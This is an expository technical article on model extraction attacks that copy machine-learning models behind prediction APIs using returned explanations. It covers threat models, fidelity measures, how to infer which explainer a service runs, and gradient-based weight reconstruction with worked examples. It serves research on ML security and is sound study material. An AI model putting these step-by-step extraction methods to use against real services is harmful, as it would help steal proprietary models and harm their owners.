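# Does a model-extraction adversary need to know the target's explanation method?

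## Model extraction and explanation methods

A model extraction attack copies a machine-learning model (the *target*) that someone else has built and put behind a prediction service. The adversary sends inputs to the service, collects the replies and trains a second model (the *surrogate*) to reproduce them. Some services attach an explanation to each prediction, such as a score for how much each entry on a loan application counted towards a refusal. An adversary may be able to use this extra information about the target to train a better surrogate, or an equally good one with fewer requests. But there are many explanation methods, their outputs can look alike and mean different things, and a service need not disclose which method it uses.

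### How extraction works

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that the attack works on commercial services. They trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that sold hosted machine learning, and then extracted those models through the ordinary query interface. Extracting one logistic regression model from Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

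A logistic regression on $d$ features returns the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot x + \beta)})$, which rearranges to $\log(p/(1-p)) = w \cdot x + \beta$. Each reply therefore gives the adversary one linear equation in the $d+1$ unknowns $w$ and $\beta$, so $d+1$ random queries are almost always enough to solve for them.

Algebra this simple seldom works on deep networks, so most attacks on them train the surrogate on examples. The adversary first chooses inputs, either by generating new ones or by drawing on *auxiliary data* (inputs it held before the attack). Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, treat this choice as an optimisation problem in which the adversary seeks the set of at most $B$ inputs whose replies carry the most information about the target. $B$ is the *query budget*, the number of requests the adversary may send,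 which is finite because services charge for requests or limit their rate. The adversary then queries the target and records each reply, which may be a label alone or a label with confidence scores, an explanation or both. It trains the surrogate by ordinary supervised learning, using the target's replies in place of true labels. Finally, the adversary, or more often the researcher evaluating the attack, compares the surrogate with the target on inputs that were not used in training.

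Adversaries extract models for several reasons. Tramèr and colleagues list avoiding the fee for each query, learning about private training data, and finding inputs that evade a spam or malware filter. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, reduce the motives to two, theft and reconnaissance. In theft, the adversary wants a model that performs the task, while in reconnaissance they want a substitute on which to rehearse a later attack against the original.

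### Fidelity and accuracy

Those two motives require different measures of success. *Accuracy* is the share of held-out inputs on which a model gives the true label. *Fidelity* is the share on which the surrogate and the target give the same label, right or wrong.

If a target correctly labels 90 of 100 held-out inputs in a binary classification task, a surrogate that disagrees with it on only three of those 90 has 97% fidelity and 87% accuracy. A surrogate that instead disagrees only on six of the 10 inputs the target got wrong has 94% fidelity and 96% accuracy. An adversary who wants to steal a working model would prefer the second surrogate, while one who wants to learn about the target would prefer the first.

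Accuracy and fidelity are often close in practice. When Jagielski and colleagues trained surrogates on 4,000 replies from an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, they measured 86.5% accuracy and 87.4% fidelity. But a paper that reports only accuracy gives only a rough idea of fidelity. If target and surrogate are each 90% accurate, fidelity can be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on how many errors they share.

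An attack that trains its surrogate also can't realistically reach 100% fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained surrogates on the outputs of one target, a Fashion-MNIST clothing classifier, and changed only the random elements of training. Fidelity on the test set was 93.4%, and giving the surrogate the target's own random seeds raised it to just 93.7%. The choice of held-out inputs matters far more, so a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which inputs were used. The same surrogates reached 67.1% on images altered to fool the target and 60.2% on random noise.

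### The explainers

An *explainer* here means an explanation method together with its settings. Most explainers below return an *attribution*, which scores each input feature, pixel or graph node. $f(x)$ is the target's score for the class in question, and $x_i$ is the $i$-th feature.

The **input gradient** method scores feature $i$ by the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes with that feature. For a linear model, this is the feature's weight. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used it in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to draw saliency maps of images, taking the magnitude of the derivative at each pixel and, in colour images, the largest magnitude across the colour channels.

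**SmoothGrad.** Gradients of deep networks can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) therefore averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k)$, where each $\varepsilon_k$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. They found that setting $\sigma$ to 10–20% of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference.

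**Integrated Gradients.** A gradient can also be zero for a feature that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat thereafter: at $x=2$ the gradient is 0. Their remedy is to add up gradients along the straight line from a neutral *baseline* $x'$, such as a black image, to the input:

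$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1 \partial_i f\big((1-t)\,x'+t\,x\big)\,dt$$

Here $\partial_i f$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores then sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, and in the example $x$ receives 1.

Class Activation Mapping (CAM) and Grad-CAM apply to convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of small grids, or feature maps, $A^k$. CAM multiplies each map by the weight $w_k$ that the last layer gives it and adds the results, giving $\sum_k w_k A^k$. It requires a network that averages each map and passes the averages straight to that layer. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) removes this restriction by replacing $w_k$ with the gradient of $f$ with respect to map $k$, averaged over the map's cells. It also sets negative totals to zero.

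*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which treats the model as a black box. LIME switches parts of the input off at random (words in a text, patches of similar pixels in an image), records the model's output for each variant, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The explanation is the linear model's coefficients for at most $K$ parts.

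**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $f_S$ be the expected output when only the features in $S$ have known values. Suppose that one learns the $d$ features one at a time, in some order $\pi$, and let $S_\pi$ be the set of those learned before feature $i$. The score of feature $i$ is

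$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\left(f_{S_\pi\cup\{i\}}-f_{S_\pi}\right)$$

which is the average change in output from learning feature $i$, over every order in which one might learn the features. The scores sum to the difference between $f(x)$ and the model's average output, its base value. LIME also fits an additive model, but Lundberg and Lee show that with its usual settings it does not recover these values.

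A *counterfactual* is a nearby input for which the model's prediction would differ. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example of a bank that refused a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but what counts as small depends on the distance measure, and several counterfactuals can be valid for the same refusal.

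A graph neural network makes predictions about nodes or whole graphs by passing information along edges. To explain a single prediction $Y$, GNNExplainer (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) searches for the small subgraph $G_S$ and node features $X_S$ that maximise the mutual information $H(Y)-H(Y\mid G_S,X_S)$, where $H$ is entropy. Since $H(Y)$ is fixed after training, this means keeping the parts that leave the network least uncertain. GNNExplainer fits one mask over the edges and another over the features, starting afresh for each prediction. PGExplainer (Luo and colleagues, 2020) instead trains one small network across many predictions, and that network can then score the edges of a new graph directly.

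| Explainer | What the recipient gets | Settings that change it |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | One number per feature or pixel | Signed values or magnitudes |
| SmoothGrad | One number per feature or pixel | Noise level, number of copies |
| Integrated Gradients | One signed number per feature or pixel | Baseline |
| CAM, Grad-CAM | A coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells for the VGG network | For Grad-CAM, the layer |
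| LIME | Up to $K$ weights on words, patches or other parts | Division into parts, kernel width, number of samples, $K$ |
| SHAP | One signed number per feature | Background data, method of estimation |
| Counterfactual | Another input, with a different prediction | Distance measure, number returned |
| GNNExplainer | A subgraph and a subset of node features | Size limits and penalties |
| PGExplainer | A score per edge, or the top-scoring subgraph | Size penalties, graphs used to train it |

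Several methods in the table return a list of numbers of the same length, and the list alone doesn't show which method produced it. Consider the linear model $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2$ at the input $(2,1)$. The input gradient is $(3,-2)$, and SmoothGrad gives the same result because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each weight by the feature's value and gives $(6,-2)$. For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee derive the score $w_i(x_i-\mathrm{E}[x_i])$ for a linear model with independent features. If the features average 1 and 3 in the background data, the scores are $(3,4)$. An adversary who mistook these SHAP scores for a gradient would wrongly conclude that raising $x_2$ raises the output.

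Explanation methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues compare Integrated Gradients with a Shapley-based method on the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, at the input $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change in output to $x_1$, while the Shapley method assigns half to each feature. They call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective", but it matters to someone trying to copy the model which of the two the service has sent.

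### Explanation gain

Before asking what a wrong guess costs, one needs to know what explanations are worth to the attack in the first place. The *explanation gain* is the fidelity of an attack minus the fidelity of the same attack without explanations. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 attack studies, write the general form as

$$\Delta = M(A \mid o,e,K,Q) - M(A \mid o,K,Q)$$

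where $M$ is the measure of success (here, fidelity), $A$ the attack, $o$ the prediction, $e$ the explanation, $K$ the auxiliary knowledge, which includes auxiliary data, and $Q$ the query budget. Only $e$ differs between the two terms.

Many papers make a looser comparison, testing a new attack that uses explanations against an older one that does not. The new attack often also has a different optimiser, architecture or way of choosing queries. Suppose the older attack reaches 78% fidelity and the new one 88%. If the new attack would reach 83% without explanations, then explanations account for five points of the gain and the other changes account for the remaining five. Measuring this split requires running the new attack without explanations. Oksuz and colleagues point to a similar case in membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data. A version of one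 explanation-guided method that used no explanations also did much better than earlier attacks.

Equal query budgets also need care, because one explanation request can require many evaluations of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues report a LIME run with 5,000 samples, and a service running LIME this way would evaluate its model 5,000 times to answer a single request from the adversary. Oksuz and colleagues ask researchers to state whether they count requests or evaluations. The query budget defined above counts requests.

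Even measurements that isolate the explanation gain usually assume that the adversary knows the explainer. Testing this assumption means measuring how fidelity changes when the adversary builds the attack for explainer A but the target runs explainer B, with the same auxiliary data, query budget and surrogate architecture. The explainer is *matched* if A and B are the same and *mismatched* if they differ, even only in their settings, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and with a white baseline are two explainers. A mismatch might have no effect on fidelity, cancel the explanation gain, or push fidelity below that of an attack that ignores explanations, because the surrogate would be learning from values that don't mean what the attack assumes.

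Whether the adversary needs to know the explanation method depends on how the attack uses the explanation. An attack that solves for the target's weights needs explanations that are gradients or can be converted into them. In *explanation alignment*, the adversary trains the surrogate so that its explanations resemble the target's, which requires choosing an explainer to run on the surrogate. An attack that uses the explanation only to choose which features to vary in the next query may need only a roughly correct ranking of them. A counterfactual can serve as an additional labelled training example regardless of which search procedure found it.

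## What the adversary knows, and what the replies reveal

Papers on model extraction often describe the adversary as either white-box, able to inspect the target's parameters, or black-box, able only to send inputs and read replies. The term "black-box" is too broad when services return explanations. One service may return only a label, another a label with a counterfactual, and another the full input gradient. All of them hide their parameters, but if the model is linear, a single gradient reveals every weight, while a single label reveals almost nothing. Oksuz and colleagues point out that "black-box" understates what a gradient service discloses, while "white-box" wrongly implies access to the parameters.

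### The threat model

Their alternative is to describe an attack by six items:

$$\mathcal{T}=\langle G,\;K_M,\;O,\;A_E,\;K_D,\;Q\rangle$$

$G$ is the adversary's goal and the asset under attack. $K_M$ is what the adversary knows about the model, such as its architecture or training data. $O$ is the prediction output, such as a label or a set of probabilities, and $A_E$ is how the adversary obtains explanations. $K_D$ is auxiliary data and knowledge. $Q$ covers the query budget and whether the adversary can adapt later queries to earlier replies.

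Auxiliary data is treated separately here because it can matter more than everything else. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) separated the effect of the adversary's data from that of its method for choosing queries, and found that access to inputs from the target's own distribution mattered most. They estimated that a random input has a one-in-ten-million chance of landing in the region that matters to a CIFAR-10 classifier, and that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost about $2,400. An adversary who sends 20 million synthetic queries therefore saves money only if each costs less than $0.00012, while one who already has 3,000 real images breaks even at $0.80 per query. If an experiment gives better data to the adversary who knows the explainer than to the one who doesn't, we can learn little about the explainer from the result.

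Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five values of $A_E$, which they call acquisition paths. The last column of the table is inferred from their definitions and is not part of their scheme.

| Path | Source of the explanation | What the adversary can know about the explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | The service's reply to the adversary's own query | Perhaps only what the output looks like |
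| Attacker-derived | The adversary's own computation, from the target's predictions or from a surrogate | Everything, since the adversary chose it |
| Secondary disclosure | Another person's report, which the adversary receives, intercepts or steals | Whatever the report states |
| Privileged access | Training or debugging data that insiders can see | Usually everything |
| Released global artifact | A published simple model that approximates the whole target | Whatever the artifact and its documentation show |

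Not knowing the explanation method is thus mainly a problem when the explanation comes from the service itself or from someone else's report. Reports are harder to use because the adversary didn't choose the input and may not know it. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) studies an adversary who tries to reconstruct a customer's private input from such a report. A report can also help an adversary create auxiliary data. For example, a bank can use the feature names in a competitor's explanation report to synthesise a realistic data set.

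### Four levels of knowledge about the explainer

None of the six items records whether the adversary knows the explanation method $\phi$ or any further resource $R$ that it uses, such as background data. Oksuz and colleagues do include both in their formula for an explanation, $e(x)=\phi(f_D,x;R)$, where $f_D$ is the model trained on data $D$. $A_E$ covers how an explanation reaches the adversary but not how the service computed it. A paper could record knowledge of $\phi$ or $R$ under $K_D$, but readers would then have trouble telling it apart from possession of data. Two papers could report the same six items even if one adversary knows that the service runs Integrated Gradients from a black image and the other sees only an unlabelled heat map.

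The ladder below is an addition to their scheme and could serve as a seventh item.

| Level | Example of what the adversary knows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form of the output | Each reply has one signed number per feature | Almost everything about the calculation |
| 2. Family | The service perturbs inputs and uses no gradients | LIME, SHAP or another perturbation method |
| 3. Named method | SHAP | Background data, treatment of correlated features, method of estimation |
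| 4. Method with settings | SHAP with a known background set, value function and sample count | Random draws |

The adversary reaches level 1 by looking at one reply. The families at level 2 follow *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), which divides attribution methods into two groups. Perturbation-based methods, such as LIME and SHAP, alter the input and measure how the output changes, so they work on any model. Backpropagation-based methods, such as the input gradient and Integrated Gradients, pass a signal back through the network.

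The step from level 3 to level 4 is larger than it looks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces the differences between attribution methods to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, which perturbed inputs count as nearby, and what quantity a backward pass conserves from layer to layer. A method's name fixes only some of these, and whoever configures the method chooses the rest. Only an adversary at level 4 can be sure that its explainer matches the target's, so a paper that says its adversary "knows the explanation method" should state which level it means.

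### What the replies of a linear model reveal

An adversary who starts at level 1 may be able to reach a higher level by examining the replies. Suppose the target is the linear model from the previous section with a constant added, $f(x)=3x_1-2x_2+0.5$, and the features average 1 and 3 in the background data. Gradient times input, one of the methods in the table, multiplies each derivative by the feature's value. The table gives the scores at two inputs, along with the remainder, which is the prediction minus the sum of the scores.

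| Explainer | Scores at (2, 1), where $f=4.5$ | Remainder | Scores at (1, 2), where $f=-0.5$ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (3, −2) | 3.5 | (3, −2) | −1.5 |
| Gradient times input; Integrated Gradients from zero | (6, −2) | 0.5 | (3, −4) | 0.5 |
| SHAP | (3, 4) | −2.5 | (0, 2) | −2.5 |

The adversary can recognize the gradient because it stays constant from one input to the next. Integrated Gradients from zero sums to $f(x)-f(0)$, which is 4 at the first input, and SHAP sums to $f(x)-f(\text{mean})$, which is 7. The adversary doesn't need to know the feature means. It only needs to compute the remainder, $f(x)$ minus the sum of the attributions, at two inputs and check that it is the same. One more query, at $(0,0)$, returns 0.5. If the remainder is also 0.5, the baseline is probably zero; if it is −2.5, zero is ruled out.

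However, a remainder of −2.5 does not establish that the method is SHAP, because Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $(1,3)$ returns the same scores as SHAP at every input to this model.

For a linear model, the adversary may not need to know the explanation method's name. When the input changes from $(1,2)$ to $(2,1)$, $x_1$ rises by 1 and its SHAP score rises by 3, while $x_2$ falls by 1 and its score rises by 2. Dividing each change in score by the change in feature gives the model's weights, 3 and −2. The same division works for Integrated Gradients. The adversary can then use the weights to solve $3(2-m_1)=3$ and $-2(1-m_2)=4$ for the feature means, 1 and 3, which describe the service's background data.

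This shortcut requires each score to depend on its own feature alone, as in Lundberg and Lee's formula for independent features. When features are correlated, the result depends on how the service fills in the features it treats as unknown. An *interventional* value function draws their values from the background data regardless of the known features, while a *conditional* one draws them from their distribution given the known features.

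Suppose both features are Gaussian with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. Under the conditional version, learning $x_1=2$ first moves the expected output from −2.5 to −0.5, a credit of 2. Learning it after $x_2$ moves the output from −1.5 to 4.5, a credit of 6. The average is 4, and the same calculation for $x_2$ gives 3. The scores are now $(4,3)$ instead of $(3,4)$, with the same sum of 7. An adversary who had correctly identified SHAP and its background data could still rank the features in the wrong order, and checking the sum would not reveal the error.

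### Checks on nonlinear models

In a nonlinear model the gradient changes from input to input, so the adversary can no longer use constancy as a test. The sum rules of Integrated Gradients and exact SHAP values still hold, but SHAP's base value, the average output, no longer equals the output at the average input. For example, if $f(x)=x^2$ and $x$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average output is 1 but $f(\text{mean})$ is 0. The remainder is still the same for every input, which is all the adversary needs.

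Gradient times input generally fails the sum rule. Sarpong and Commey use the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients from zero gives each feature ½, while gradient times input gives each feature 1, for a sum of 2. A Shapley value with a zero baseline also gives ½ and ½, so the sum rule distinguishes gradient times input from the other two methods but can't distinguish Integrated Gradients from the Shapley value.

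Estimation error can also reveal the explanation method. Integrated Gradients approximates its integral in steps, typically 20 to 300, so the sum of its scores is slightly off. KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating SHAP values by regression, constrains the scores to add up to the correct total, so their sum is exact even when the individual scores are noisy. If an adversary sends the same input twice and the scores change but their sum doesn't, KernelSHAP is a good guess. A service can prevent this test from working by fixing its random seed or reusing stored replies.

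These sum checks require the prediction on the scale that the service explains. An adversary who receives only labels cannot run them. An adversary who receives a probability $p$ for a two-class model may need to convert it to $\log(p/(1-p))$ first, because many services explain that quantity instead.

 Sarpong and Commey, for example, define attributions for multi-class models on the score before its conversion to a probability.

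Two further checks don't use the sum. Integrated Gradients multiplies by $x_i-x_i'$, so a feature that equals its baseline value scores exactly zero in any model. In the linear example, setting $x_1$ to 0 gives a score of 0 under Integrated Gradients from zero, 3 under the gradient and −3 under SHAP. With a black baseline, every black pixel in an image scores zero. A single zero is weak evidence, because the feature may have no effect at that input, but zeros at many different inputs are hard to explain otherwise.

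The other check is whether the scores $\phi$ are a gradient. If they are, a small step $h$ in any direction $u$ should change the output by about $h\,\phi\cdot u$, which the adversary can test with one extra query. The predictions need enough decimal places to show such a small change. SmoothGrad fails the test wherever the gradient varies within the range of the noise, because its signed average is the gradient of a blurred version of the model.

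### Rounded, normalised and shortened replies

Services often process explanations before returning them, which affects some checks more than others. Rounding to two decimals introduces an error of up to 0.005 per score. Over 20 features, the sum is typically off by about 0.013 and at most by 0.1, which is tolerable. Over the 50,176 pixels of a 224-by-224 image, the typical error is about 0.65, which makes a sum check on a probability useless.

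Normalisation weakens the adversary's checks more. If the service divides each reply by its total magnitude, the three sets of scores at $(2,1)$ become $(0.6,-0.4)$, $(0.75,-0.25)$ and $(0.43,0.57)$. The adversary can then rescale almost any reply to satisfy the sum rule, so the rule tests only whether the sign of the total matches the sign of $f(x)-f(x')$. The zero check still works because zeros remain zeros after division. The gradient check can still compare two directions, but it requires another query. If the service returns magnitudes without signs, the zero check is the main one left.

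Many services might return only the $k$ largest scores. If a reply lists five of 20 features and the smallest listed score is 0.1, the 15 hidden scores could together add between −1.5 and 1.5 to the total. The zero check can then rule out a zero baseline but not confirm one. A feature that stays on the list after the adversary sets it to zero shows that the baseline is not zero, but a feature that drops off may just have a small score.

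### Methods that give the same replies

Some methods cannot be told apart, however many queries the adversary sends. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove that five methods give the same attributions on linear models when the baseline is zero: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, ε-LRP and occlusion. DeepLIFT and ε-LRP both pass the prediction back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs of each unit, but DeepLIFT works with differences from a baseline. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in output.

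Several of these methods also coincide on some nonlinear networks. Ancona and colleagues show that ε-LRP equals gradient times input when the network's only nonlinearities are ReLUs, units that pass positive values and set negative ones to zero. If the network also has no bias terms, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, both with a zero baseline, give the same result too. Integrated Gradients does so because scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor, so the gradient is constant along the line from zero to the input.

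If two explanation methods always return the same scores on the target, an adversary who only reads those scores loses nothing by confusing the methods. Confusing them can still hurt an adversary who uses explanation alignment, because this involves running the guessed method on the surrogate, which may have a different architecture. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to give meaningful scores on networks with sigmoid units. If the target uses ReLUs and the surrogate uses sigmoids, gradient times input and ε-LRP give the same scores on the target but different scores on the surrogate.

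### How far explainers disagree

Outside these special cases, the effect of a wrong guess should depend partly on how much the methods' outputs differ. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compares LIME, KernelSHAP, the input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad on four data sets. Its measures include the overlap between two methods' top $k$ features, agreement on the signs and order of those features, and rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones.

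On COMPAS, a data set with seven features about criminal defendants, the gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But each method in one pair disagreed strongly with both methods in the other. For a neural network, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple inputs. Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit data set with 20 features.

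An example from Ancona and colleagues shows why the gradient-based methods split in this way. A model predicts future capital as $1.05x_1+10x_2$ from investments of $100,000 and $1,000. The gradient ranks $x_2$ first, because an extra dollar there earns more. Gradient times input ranks $x_1$ first, because it contributes $105,000 of the total and $x_2$ only $10,000. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a small change in an investment, while gradient times input measures how much the whole investment contributes.

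Level 2 of the ladder may therefore be of little use to an adversary. The gradient and Integrated Gradients can rank features in opposite orders even though they belong to the same family. On images, Krishna and colleagues measured a rank correlation of 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad across pixels, and 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP across larger patches. The two figures are hard to compare because pixels and patches are different units, but the first shows that methods in the same family can produce almost uncorrelated rankings. On news text, most pairs of methods agreed on both the identity and the rank of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

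How much explanation methods disagree depends partly on the task and on how the target was trained. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026) found high agreement among most methods on regression tasks over relational databases, and often perfect agreement between two estimators of Shapley values. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can control while training the model. The results of a mismatch experiment on one target may therefore not hold for another.

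These studies measured how far the explanations differ, but none ran an extraction attack, and the effect on a surrogate's fidelity could be larger or smaller than those differences suggest. One reason for caution is that two explanations that rank features differently can both contain usable information about the target. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight common methods, including all six that Krishna and colleagues tested, approximate the model locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and loss function they use.

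### Can an adversary identify the explainer?

No published study appears to test whether an adversary can identify an explainer from its output. The checks above follow from the definitions of the methods, and nobody seems to have measured how often they succeed against a real service or how many queries they need.

The closest research is about whether a service's explanations are honest. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a user cannot tell from a single explanation whether a remote service is lying about its reasons. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who collects many predictions and explanations and checks whether they are consistent with each other. The auditor needs several data points inside the small region that each explanation describes, which can take an impractically large number of queries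 in high dimensions.

That result doesn't transfer directly to model extraction. The auditor receives points drawn at random from the data, whereas an adversary can place queries as close together as the service allows. The adversary also wants to know which method produced the scores, which is a different problem from checking whether those scores describe the model well. And the framework leaves out Shapley-based methods, because it isn't clear what region they describe.

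Whatever queries it chooses, the adversary still cannot rule out that the replies are input gradients unless it assumes that the target is reasonably well behaved. We can specify any outputs and gradients at a finite set of distinct inputs, and some smooth function will match them. Any set of replies could therefore be the input gradients of some sufficiently irregular model. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion, that explanations in general reveal little about a function unless the recipient can already assume that it is simple or robust.

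*ExpProof* (2025) proposes that services use zero-knowledge proofs to show customers that they ran the explanation algorithm correctly. These proofs establish a claim without revealing the secrets behind it, so the model can stay confidential. If the proof names the algorithm, an adversary among the customers learns which one the service uses.

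## Attacks that read the explanation as a gradient

Some extraction attacks put the explanation into a formula that holds only for input gradients, so the adversary needs either a gradient or a way to convert the explanation into one. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018), the adversary solves for the target's weights or fits a surrogate to its gradients. In *MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021), the adversary uses the gradients to choose which inputs to send next.

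### Linear models

The gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, so Milli and colleagues need only one query to recover the model. In the running example, the service returns the gradient $(3,-2)$ and the prediction $f(2,1)=4.5$. The adversary takes the weights from the gradient, then solves $3\cdot2-2\cdot1+b=4.5$ to get the constant $b=0.5$.

The adversary still has to know which output the service differentiated. In a logistic regression with probability $p$, the gradient of the log-odds is $w$, but the gradient of $p$ is $p(1-p)w$. Milli and colleagues divide the gradient of $p$ by $p(1-p)$, which the adversary can compute from the prediction.

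Suppose the running example gives the log-odds of a loan approval, and the adversary forgets to divide the returned gradient by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the approval probability. At $(2,1)$, $p$ is 0.989 and the returned gradient is about $(0.033,-0.022)$. If the adversary uses those numbers as weights on the log-odds, the constant has to rise to 4.46 to match the target at that point, and the surrogate then approves almost everyone. At $(1,3)$ it gives an approval probability of 0.99, while the target gives 0.08.

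### SHAP scores taken for weights

Mistaking one explanation method for another can do as much damage. If the service returns SHAP scores, its reply at $(2,1)$ is $(3,4)$. An adversary who takes these scores for a gradient solves $3\cdot2+4\cdot1+b=4.5$, gets $b=-5.5$ and builds the surrogate $3x_1+4x_2-5.5$. The surrogate matches the target at the queried input, and its first weight is correct everywhere. At $(1,3)$, however, it returns 9.5, while the target returns −2.5.

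The surrogate's fidelity depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose the two features are independent and normally distributed, with means 1 and 3 and variance 1, and a positive score means approval. The surrogate then agrees with the target on about 26% of inputs. An adversary who ignored the explanation and always predicted refusal would agree on 76%.

The reply that made the first surrogate inaccurate contains SHAP scores for independent features. An adversary who knows this needs only one more query to copy the model exactly, by dividing the change in each score by the change in its feature, as in the previous section. At $(2,2)$, the second score falls from 4 to 2, which gives the true weight of −2. Two queries that differ in every feature are enough to copy a linear model of any size, whereas an adversary with only predictions needs 785 queries if the model takes 28-by-28 images.

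The division gives the wrong weight if the features have correlation 0.5 and the service uses the conditional value function. The second score then falls from 3 to 1.75 between the same two inputs, which gives a weight of −1.25. Only an adversary at level 4 of the ladder, who knows the method's settings, would avoid that mistake.

### Two-layer networks

Milli and colleagues also prove a result for a network with one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU units,

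$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i\max(A_i\cdot x,\,0)$$

where $A_i$ is the vector of input weights for unit $i$. Each unit switches on or off where $A_i\cdot x=0$, and these boundaries divide the input space into regions. Within a region the gradient is constant, because it is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the units that are on. Crossing one boundary adds or removes one term, so the gradients on its two sides differ by exactly $w_iA_i$, up to sign.

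The algorithm draws a random line through the input space and uses binary search to look for points where the gradient changes, halving an interval until it probably contains only one such point. It records the difference between the gradients at the two ends of the interval, then moves along the line to the next one. After $h$ searches it has every $w_iA_i$ up to sign, and a further $2h$ predictions give it a system of linear equations for the signs.

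Take $f(x)=2\max(x_1,0)-3\max(x_2,0)$. The gradient is $(2,0)$ at $(1,-1)$ and $(2,-3)$ at $(1,1)$. The difference, $(0,-3)$, is the second unit's contribution.

The whole procedure takes $O(h\log(h/\delta))$ queries to succeed with probability $1-\delta$, regardless of the number of inputs $d$. That is close to the minimum, since the network has $dh+h$ parameters and each query returns only about $d$ numbers. An adversary without gradients can run the same algorithm by estimating each gradient from small changes to the $d$ inputs, which takes $O(dh\log(h/\delta))$ queries.

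The theorem assumes that the $A_i$ have length 1, that no two are collinear and that all are linearly independent. The first two assumptions lose no generality, because one can rescale or merge units to satisfy them, but linear independence rules out any network with more hidden units than inputs. The formula also has no bias terms and only one hidden layer. *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, by Chen, Klivans and Meka, later gave a polynomial-time algorithm for arbitrary one-hidden-layer ReLU networks that uses only predictions. It guarantees a small average squared error on Gaussian inputs, while Milli and colleagues recover the function exactly.

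This algorithm is very sensitive to the explanation method because it treats any change in the reply as a boundary crossing. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns $(2,-3)$ at $(1,1)$ and $(2,-1.5)$ at $(1,0.5)$, though both points are in the same region. An adversary who took these for gradients would find false boundaries everywhere and record meaningless rows. One who knew the method would divide each score by its feature value and get $(2,-3)$ both times, and the algorithm would then work as designed. SmoothGrad is harder to undo because, near a boundary, some of its noisy copies of the input fall on the other side and blur the jump that the algorithm needs to detect.

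### Fitting a surrogate to gradients

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues train a surrogate instead of using the exact algorithm. The surrogate learns to match both the target's predictions and its gradients, a simple form of explanation alignment, while a control surrogate learns from predictions alone. Both have the target's architecture and draw their queries at random from the same 10,000 images, so the comparison isolates the effect of the gradients, but the paper measures accuracy rather than fidelity.

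On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the surrogate of a small convolutional network needed 10 gradient queries or 1,000 prediction queries to reach 95% accuracy. Copying the same kind of network trained on CIFAR-10 took 100 gradient queries or 10,000 prediction queries. For two larger CIFAR-10 networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the queries needed to reach 75% accuracy by a factor of 10 rather than 100.

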